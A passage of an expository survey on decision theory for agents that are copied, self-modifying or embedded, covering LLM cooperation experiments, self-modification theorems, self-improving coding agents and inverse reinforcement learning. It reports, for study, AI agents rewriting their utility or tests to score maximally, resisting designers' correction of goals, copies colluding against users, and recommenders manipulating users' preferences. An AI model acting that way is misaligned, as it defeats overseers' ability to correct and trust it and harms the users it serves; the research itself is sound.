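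Another experiment by Kundu and colleagues is a harder test for the evidential interpretation. They told the models that a score came from comparing the players' random die rolls or coin tosses. An evidential reasoner should ignore such a score because it is not evidence about the other player's choice. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated more when it was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. At least part of the effect seems to come from the mention of similarity itself.

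The researchers also measured the models' actual similarity by comparing their answers to existing sets of test questions, then had the models play with the resulting scores. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, where full cooperation would give 2 and full defection 1. Scores based on very difficult academic questions, on which the models often disagreed, led to an average of only 1.02. When the models instead judged one another's answers and reasoning on those academic questions, the similarity scores were much higher and the average payoff rose to 1.62. One of the players, GPT 5.4 mini, defects at any score, so a high score could lead its partner to cooperate with a defector.

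Ten answers per setting is a small sample. A model that cooperates a fifth of the time would defect in all ten answers in about one test out of nine. The fall in Claude Haiku's cooperation from 70% to zero is too large to be chance, but the exact peak rate is uncertain. Kundu and colleagues also chose their models partly to limit costs, so several are among their makers' cheaper models. They cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory.

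Other studies also disagree about how stable such behaviour is. Kundu and colleagues found no qualitative difference when they multiplied all the payoffs by 3 or by 10. But *More at Stake* (2026), which studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, found that cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs and on the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after an instruction to be selfish than after one to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after the instruction to be cooperative.

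### Correlation without influence

A causal theorist can accept these findings and still hold that the twins should defect. One twin's choice does not affect the other's, and under the original payoffs defecting gains 2 points if the other twin cooperates and 1 point if it defects. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at any similarity score. They present similarity equilibrium mainly as a description of how models decide, and doubt they can settle how an ideally rational agent would decide.

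Meulemans and colleagues go further and defend evidential reasoning as rational for embedded agents. They argue in part that an agent predicts better when its beliefs link it to similar agents. This is a stronger reason to hold such beliefs than to base choices on them. A causal theorist could use the link to predict correctly that both twins will do the same thing, then ignore it when deciding, because the decision does not affect the other twin.

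The dispute closely resembles the one over the absent-minded driver. Kundu and colleagues point out that one can treat exact copies as a single forgetful player who acts several times. An evidential reasoner considers changing the move on every occasion, while a causal reasoner considers changing only the present one. Aumann, Hart and Perry's method of varying one exit at a time corresponds to the causal view.

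The disagreement largely disappears for someone who designs both twins. A developer who trains a model causes all its copies to behave as they do. If the aim is for the copies to earn as much as possible when they play each other, even a causal theorist would train them to cooperate and get 3 each instead of 1. This reasoning doesn't extend to models from different companies that are alike because they learned from overlapping data, since changing one of them doesn't change the other. Cooperation between copies may also harm other people, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against their users.

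### Similarity that models infer for themselves

A stated score may prompt a model to think about similarity when it otherwise would not. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents built on large pretrained models inferred how alike they were from records of play. According to Kundu and colleagues, some records were of the two agents playing each other, and others were of each playing separately against the same scripted characters. Agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation. The records from separate games are especially informative because agents that have never met have no past treatment of each other to reward or punish.

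*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperated more with each other when their internal representations were more alike. This is weaker evidence of evidential reasoning, because thinking alike makes some of the games easier, such as guessing a word from the other player's clue, even if neither player considers the resemblance.

Models might cooperate with copies of themselves because they favour their own kind or because they expect a copy to choose as they do. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these explanations in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices would match their own as with a copy whose choices would match, so cooperation depended on the expected match rather than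 the other player's identity.

Za and colleagues also tested how well a model's behaviour in a few games predicts its behaviour in others. After being calibrated on only 5 to 10 scenarios, their method explained about half of the variation in a model's decisions in new scenarios, and 70% in the best case. Models from different families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

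## Agents that change their own decision procedure

In the cases so far, something else predicted, copied or damaged the agent's decision procedure. An agent's own actions can also change the procedure. A program with access to its own source code might patch it, and a Mars rover might drive into a rock that damages its computer. Such agents violate constancy, and to choose well they have to judge actions that affect how they will choose later.

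### An action that replaces the policy

In the standard model, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[ u + γ V(π, h′) ],

where u is the utility of the next step, h′ is the history once the next percept has arrived, and V(π, h′) is the value of following policy π from there. Utility is a score for how good a step is, and reward is one example. The same π appears on the right whichever action the agent considers, so, like the equation for V, the formula misjudges actions that change the policy. If a robot can either turn left, or turn left and erase half its program, both actions get the same value as long as they lead to the same next percept and utility.

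In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues represent self-modification by splitting each action into two parts. One part acts on the world, like a chess move, and the other selects the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that selects its current policy again leaves itself unchanged.

A model of an agent that can change its own policy cannot include an action for selecting each possible policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, and histories record past actions. If every policy could be selected by some action, there would be at least as many histories as policies. But n histories and two or more actions allow at least 2ⁿ policies, which is more than n even when n is infinite. Everitt and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting an action contain only the name of a policy, such as the text of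 a computer program, and they accept that some policies have no name.

An agent's first policy chooses only its immediate successor. That successor chooses the third policy, and may pick one that the first would have rejected. The designer therefore has to specify which policy's choices the agent should expect, and which goals it should use to judge them. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* warns that if an agent comes to treat "become a different type of agent" as one more action, it might turn itself into one without the properties its designers wanted.

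### Three ways to judge a modified self

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but expects the modified policy to choose its future actions.

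Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text and gets its utility from winning. A bug in the interface also lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is a whole game, and the program wins 60% of games when its utility depends on winning but would win only 10% if it didn't. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10 after discounting.

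| Agent | Judges later games by | Expects later moves from | Value of carrying on | Value of the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 10 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The modified policy | 6 | 1.5 | Carries on |

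The hedonistic agent counts a full point for every game, because its new utility function will do so. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep trying to win, so it is indifferent to the command. If the command raised its chance of winning the present game by one percentage point, it would value the command at 6.01 and enter it. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the present game and 0.1 from each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5.

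These results are general. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, and that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. Their main theorem is about the realistic agent. Let π₁ be its first policy and π_t its policy at step t. If π₁ is optimal, then on every history that the agent actually reaches,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

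where Q₁ measures value by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but every new version serves the old goal as well as the first version would have. The reason is that a successor that chose worse after some possible percept would be worth less to select, so an optimal policy would not select it.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and that its percepts do not depend on those modifications. It does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board software to receive rewards for games it has not won, because the tampering changes the program's percepts but not its utility function.

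Preserving goals also has drawbacks. If designers specified the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built the agent to learn its utility function over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. A realistic agent may also remove its own random exploration, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects. Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI relies on such exploration.

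### The argument for goal preservation

The informal argument that capable agents will keep their goals is older. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to want. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to refuse the new goal.

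On this argument, an agent's goals stay constant because of its own choices, so the theorist doesn't have to assume that they do. But Omohundro expects the same systems to keep changing their algorithms and hardware, since a more efficient algorithm improves performance at every later step.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. An agent might have the odd goal that its stored utility function should read zero. It might delete a part of the function that it never expects to use, to save space. Or it might give itself a taste for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from harming it. The taste for revenge helps the agent for the same reason that one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem, because others can learn how the agent decides before it acts. Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by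 assuming that percepts do not depend on modifications.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that it does not. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal will do worse by that goal, but it no longer has the goal by then, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. The chess example suggests a reply, because the realistic agent still wants to win when it considers the command, and by that goal the command is worth 1.5 against 6. The timing argument therefore seems to need a standard of rationality weaker than maximising expected utility. Gallow uses decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would have some bias towards preserving them.

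### Small errors in choosing a successor

The realistic agent in the theorem always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an "ε-optimiser", whose choices may fall short of the best expected value by up to ε. They prove that after t steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from then on can be roughly as large as

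min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The first term grows exponentially with t because the agent discounts later losses when it selects a successor. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start also tolerates a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The second term is the most any agent could lose.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01, and suppose the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, so its discounted total is at most 10. Each policy hands over to the next one on a list. The first 66 policies earn 1 point each, and all later ones earn nothing. Measured from the start, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is below ε, so the first policy counts as nearly perfect. From step 67 onwards, the agent loses everything it could have earned.

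Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 however long it runs, because it selects successors with the same slightly wrong goal. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for errors in an agent's beliefs and in its discount rate.

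The argument that self-modification makes the ε-optimiser dangerous depends on the assumption that an unmodified ε-optimiser stays within ε of the best value in every situation it could reach. Without that assumption, a single unchanging policy could also earn 1 point for 66 steps and nothing afterwards. The assumption is plausible if the same good program makes each choice afresh. A self-modifying agent lacks this protection because a different program is choosing by step 67.

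Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody corrects it. They do not predict that every such agent will decline so badly. The decline does not matter to an agent that really cares so little about step 67, but it does matter to designers who want good long-term results and discount later rewards only to keep the calculations manageable. Omohundro's argument gives these designers reason to expect that an agent would try to keep its goals, but not that an imperfect agent would succeed.

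The analysis also keeps the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment, since the agent modifies itself only through special actions. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to define self-modification for an embedded agent, which is not clearly separate from its environment.

### An agent smaller than its world

Even an agent whose goals never change may have reason to keep changing how it pursues them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". A delivery robot might have only enough memory for the streets of one district. It does best to learn each district when it gets there and forget the last, because any fixed map it could store would leave out most of the city.

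*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also presents an opposing view, based on the idea that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, training in a sufficiently rich simulation might produce an agent that can act well in the real world without further learning.

Researchers have usually modelled a big world by limiting the agent's memory, computing power or energy. These limits can be arbitrary, and they make it hard to study what happens as agents get larger. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent being embedded in its environment. The environment is a computation that can run any program and whose parts all change by the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and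 white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

A computationally embedded agent is a finite region of such an environment. Some of its cells hold its input, some its output and some its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another, which corresponds to a learning rule, updates the internal state. The environment carries out both functions. The agent has finitely many cells and the grid is infinite, so the world is always bigger than the agent.

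Lewandowski and colleagues recover the standard model as a special case. They prove that if the input cells are the only outside influence on an agent's internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to one that acts on a partially observable Markov decision process. An embedded agent can therefore have an exact boundary, but only if everything that reaches its internal state counts as an observation, including whatever damages it.

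Lewandowski and colleagues measure continued adaptation by what they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

K is the length of a shortest program, as in AIXI's weights. Here, the program outputs the agent's next T inputs and outputs. For K(future | past), the program can also read the agent's earlier inputs and outputs. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple even without its past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score highly, an agent must behave in a way that is complex but predictable from its past. The highest score it can reach depends on its capacity.

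No program can compute K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. They compare two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one with frozen parameters and one that keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen predictor's total squared error minus the learning predictor's. If the agent's predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and interactivity is zero.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The result follows largely from how they define the goal, and it does not hold for every goal, as Behdin and colleagues' example of the checkers engine shows. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain high interactivity could also learn other kinds of behaviour, but they have not tested this.

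In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and tried to produce actions that the learning predictor could predict and the frozen one could not. The experiment compared two types of deep network as the agent's policy. One was linear, so its layers could only scale and add their inputs. The other used ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and allow a network to represent far more functions.

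The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions traced a wave that kept changing, so a fixed predictor could predict a short stretch of it but not the whole. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and deepening it helped much more. Lewandowski and colleagues link the collapse to "loss of plasticity", a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. An agent whose parameters can change indefinitely may therefore still stop adapting. However, the experiment had no outside world, and a linear network would be too limited for many practical tasks.

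### Programs that rewrite their own code

Engineers have built systems that change much of their own decision procedure. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are impractical for real programs, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

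The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Successful versions go into the archive for later rounds to build on. One run takes about two weeks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system raised its success rate from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a set of software problems to fix. Later systems have scored higher, including one that solved 78.3% of 60 tasks, but they used different language models and selections of tasks.

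The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the step that reviews its past results and writes an instruction about what to improve next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, argue that this design works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry might not have the same effect. Their own system combines the part that performs the task and the part that makes modifications in a single program that can edit both.

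| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tools for doing the task | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule that picks which version to modify | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests that score each version | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on a coding benchmark, and did better at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. They also developed ways to store memories and track their own performance. Zhang and colleagues then took hyperagents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks and had them try to improve at grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The earlier experience helped, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the hyperagent that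 makes modifications.

The fixed tests play the role that the original utility function plays for Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. The experimenters hold the goal constant, so the system does not have to. If a hyperagent could also edit its tests, it could give itself the maximum score, as the hedonistic chess program does. Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify even its evaluation. Testing each new version also gives some protection against the growing errors that Tětek and colleagues describe, but only against failures the tests detect.

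Other systems change different parts of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, or change at different times. The model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* edits its weights, which *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves to future work. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. An engineer can still use the fixed-procedure model for a single version of the Darwin Gödel Machine during a test, or for the outer loop that generates and scores versions. But knowing the outer loop is not enough to predict how the system will fix a particular bug after two weeks of rewriting, because that depends on the code it has written for itself by then.

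## Inferring the values of people who change

What people want can change, as can how they pursue it. A machine meant to help them usually has to infer what they want from what they do, and the standard method assumes that their wants stay the same.

### From actions to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

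A simpler method, behaviour cloning, copies the person's actions. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a car learns to turn right at a particular intersection. The copied turn is useless in another town, but a reward for short, safe journeys would still apply there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites IRL's success in guiding self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar places.

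To get from actions to rewards, IRL needs an assumption about how people choose. If it assumes that they always take the best action, a single slip can rule out the correct reward. Many methods therefore assume that people are "noisily rational" and take better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. This is the softmax formula. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1, they pick the better of two actions 73% of the time if the values differ by 1. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference with this formula tolerates many wrong assumptions about how people choose, while inference that assumes perfect choice tolerates none.

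The algorithm guesses a reward function R, calculates how probable the formula makes the observed actions, and adjusts R to raise that probability. The probability of the whole record is a product,

P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(a_n | s_n),

and the same R determines every factor. This is where the method assumes constancy, as Flint pointed out. If R could differ freely at every step, one could explain any record by supposing that at each moment the person wanted to do exactly what they did. That explanation would predict nothing about the next step.

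### Salad in the morning, pizza in the evening

Suppose a person orders dinner in advance on some days, at breakfast, and on other days waits until seven in the evening. In ten morning orders they choose salad nine times and pizza once. In ten evening orders they choose pizza nine times and salad once. With two options and β = 1, the softmax formula becomes

ln [ P(salad) / P(pizza) ] = R(salad) − R(pizza).

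The morning orders imply a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of salad, and the evening orders imply the same difference in favour of pizza. If a single fixed reward has to fit all twenty orders, the best estimate of the difference is zero, because the orders are evenly split. That estimate predicts that the person will choose each dish half the time, which is wrong for both morning and evening.

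The model fits the data again if the reward can depend on the time of day. This adds one parameter and raises the probability of the twenty observed orders from about one in a million to about 1.5 in a thousand.

The new reward function is enough for predicting orders, but an assistant that has learned it still has to order tonight's dinner. It could follow the morning preference and order salad, or follow the evening preference and order pizza. The reward function describes both preferences accurately but gives no reason to serve one instead of the other.

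It is also unclear whether the person's wants change during the day. They may want salad all along and give in to temptation in the evening. Many people plan to wait for a better outcome and then reverse their choice when the moment comes. Or the person may want pizza all along and order salad in the morning because it makes them feel virtuous. Both explanations fit the twenty orders as well as a real change of preference does.

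### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. If p is the planner and R the reward function, the person's policy is π = p(R). The softmax formula is one assumption about p. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose an observer knows π completely, and so can predict what the person will do in every state. They ask whether the observer can work out p and R.

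The observer cannot infer the reward function from π alone, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The table applies three of their planner-reward pairs to the dinner orders.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | They want nothing and order out of habit |
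| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | They want exactly what they order and never make mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they order and always choose the worst dish |

An assistant that believed the last pair would try to bring the diner the opposite of every order.

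When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by K, the program length used in AIXI's weights.

1. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour produces π when one applies the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
2. A few lines of code are enough to build each pair in the table from π. These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
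3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like these probably make a reasonable pair longer than the pairs in the table.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

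The third step is a conjecture and can be challenged. Something in the brain produces the behaviour, so the shortest description of the policy π might consist of a reasonable planner and a reasonable reward. Physics also allows silly splits, such as putting the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and having the laws do nothing, yet physicists still trust simplicity as a guide.

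This objection does not apply to another pair, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. This pair produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and the extra minus signs add only a few bits to the program. If they add four, a simplicity prior like AIXI's makes the reversed pair only 16 times less probable than the original, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

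Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's values requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Claims about what an agent is "really" doing

The earlier example of two noughts-and-crosses programs showed that behaviour does not reveal how an agent computes its moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that it does not reveal the agent's goals either. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a person or a machine is maximising some quantity has assumed a planner, and the same evidence would support a different goal if they had assumed a different planner.

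Looking inside an agent can help researchers infer its values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But this works only if a variable with a name like "probability of winning" represents that probability. In a human brain, researchers would first have to find out what the relevant signals mean.

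Behaviour can still reveal a lot under suitable assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that observers of a navigation task could infer agents' motivations almost perfectly, but could infer the agents' belief systems less than half the time. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, even inferring the motivations must depend on something besides behaviour, such as a limited list of candidate motivations.

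### When the assistant can change the person

An assistant may also influence the preferences it is trying to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem separately from inference by assuming that the assistant already knows every reward function a person could come to have.

Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a "cognitive state" θ to the ordinary kind. It includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

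P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so the AI's action a can change the person's next cognitive state as well as the outside world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can also evaluate what happens while the person is in a different state.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

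| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made in his state at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy is to convert him, although he objects at the start. Changing Bob raises the total, so nobody has to program the system to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks have an objective of this kind.

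A general version of this result has also been proved for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem, since a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait even if users later lose trust in it.

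Another possible solution is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences. This protects Bob if he starts in his original state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. It can also change people in ways they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

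Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, or makes the person unhappy later |
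| Natural shifts | What the person's would have been at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do and still allows clickbait |
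| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every reward function the person could have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product.

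A better formula might not solve the problem. In another example, when Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. The two cases have the same states, actions and numbers, so any rule that uses only these must give the same recommendation for both.

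Modellers can still use the fixed-procedure model, in a sense. Carroll and colleagues prove that anyone who has chosen an objective can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward, provided the state records the whole history. But they must first decide whose judgement counts, and the rewriting does not help with that decision.

### Tracking changes in what people want

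Flint allowed that IRL might still work for changing values if there were limits on how fast they could change. Recent methods impose limits of this kind. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest switches in reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps adjusting its estimate by steps of constant size, so it can follow a reward that occasionally jumps.

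*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) infers an agent's separate goals and what makes it switch between them. One earlier model let rewards change only smoothly. Another allowed sudden switches but had no memory, so it could not represent a switch caused by a gradual build-up of hunger or fatigue. All these methods assume some planner, and that assumption must be right for them to identify when a reward appears to change.

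Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral choices change over a short time. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session. They analysed responses from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

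On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the features favoured different answers. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, and found that these models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew.

Instability makes people harder to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on individual participants' choices, using a two-option version of the softmax formula. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 whose answers and models were both relatively stable. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

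Choices alone did not show why people had changed. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

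Talking to an AI system can itself change a person's priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 American adults, people who discussed a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini shifted their priorities towards personal concerns, compared with people who used a non-interactive AI control. The researchers' prompt did not mention values or tell the models to favour any direction. The shift had receded by the next task, but a person might already have made the decision by then.

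In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and instead govern how AI systems affect the way preferences develop. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to those people on reflection. These standards are more informative than a single reward, but they do not resolve the difficulty with Bob and Diana, because someone must still decide which influences count as manipulation.

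### The case for fixed values

A fixed reward may be good enough over short periods. In the kidney study, most answers to repeated cases stayed the same for up to two weeks, and answers to the easier cases were even more stable. A system that helps with this week's decisions may lose little by using last week's preferences, and its makers can update those preferences regularly. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that updating does not undo the system's influence. Once the system has made Bob a conspiracy theorist, a new survey will record that he wants more conspiracy theories.

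Some apparent changes in preference also come from people learning more about how to achieve the same ends. A person who stops ordering prawns after discovering an allergy cares about their health as much as before. Someone who refuses a second breakfast still likes breakfast. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would generally be strange to count such cases as changes in reward. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people often keep the same goal while switching between ways of reaching it. They describe layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, which tend to last longer. A model with fixed values and changing beliefs might therefore work in cases where a model with fixed wants fails.

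Even the deeper layers change, though more slowly. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys in which values differ between generations, and evidence that older people give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. Treating a change in someone's choices as learning also requires an assumption about their planner, because new goals could produce the same choices.

A model with fixed values also gives an assistant a reason to influence people's beliefs. If the diner values both health and taste, an assistant could increase their satisfaction by persuading them that pizza is healthy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could prevent this by judging outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The assistant would then gain nothing by deceiving the diner, but its designer would need to know which beliefs are correct.

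## A mouse, a thermostat and a trained network: deciding what the agent is

Methods for inferring what an agent wants begin with a known agent, such as the diner who orders salad or pizza. With machines, it is often unclear which part of a system is the agent. In a chess program, the agent might be the trained network, the network plus the search that uses it, or the process that trained the network. The fixed-procedure model doesn't settle this, because it describes an agent's policy only after someone has specified what the agent is.

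### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

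Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

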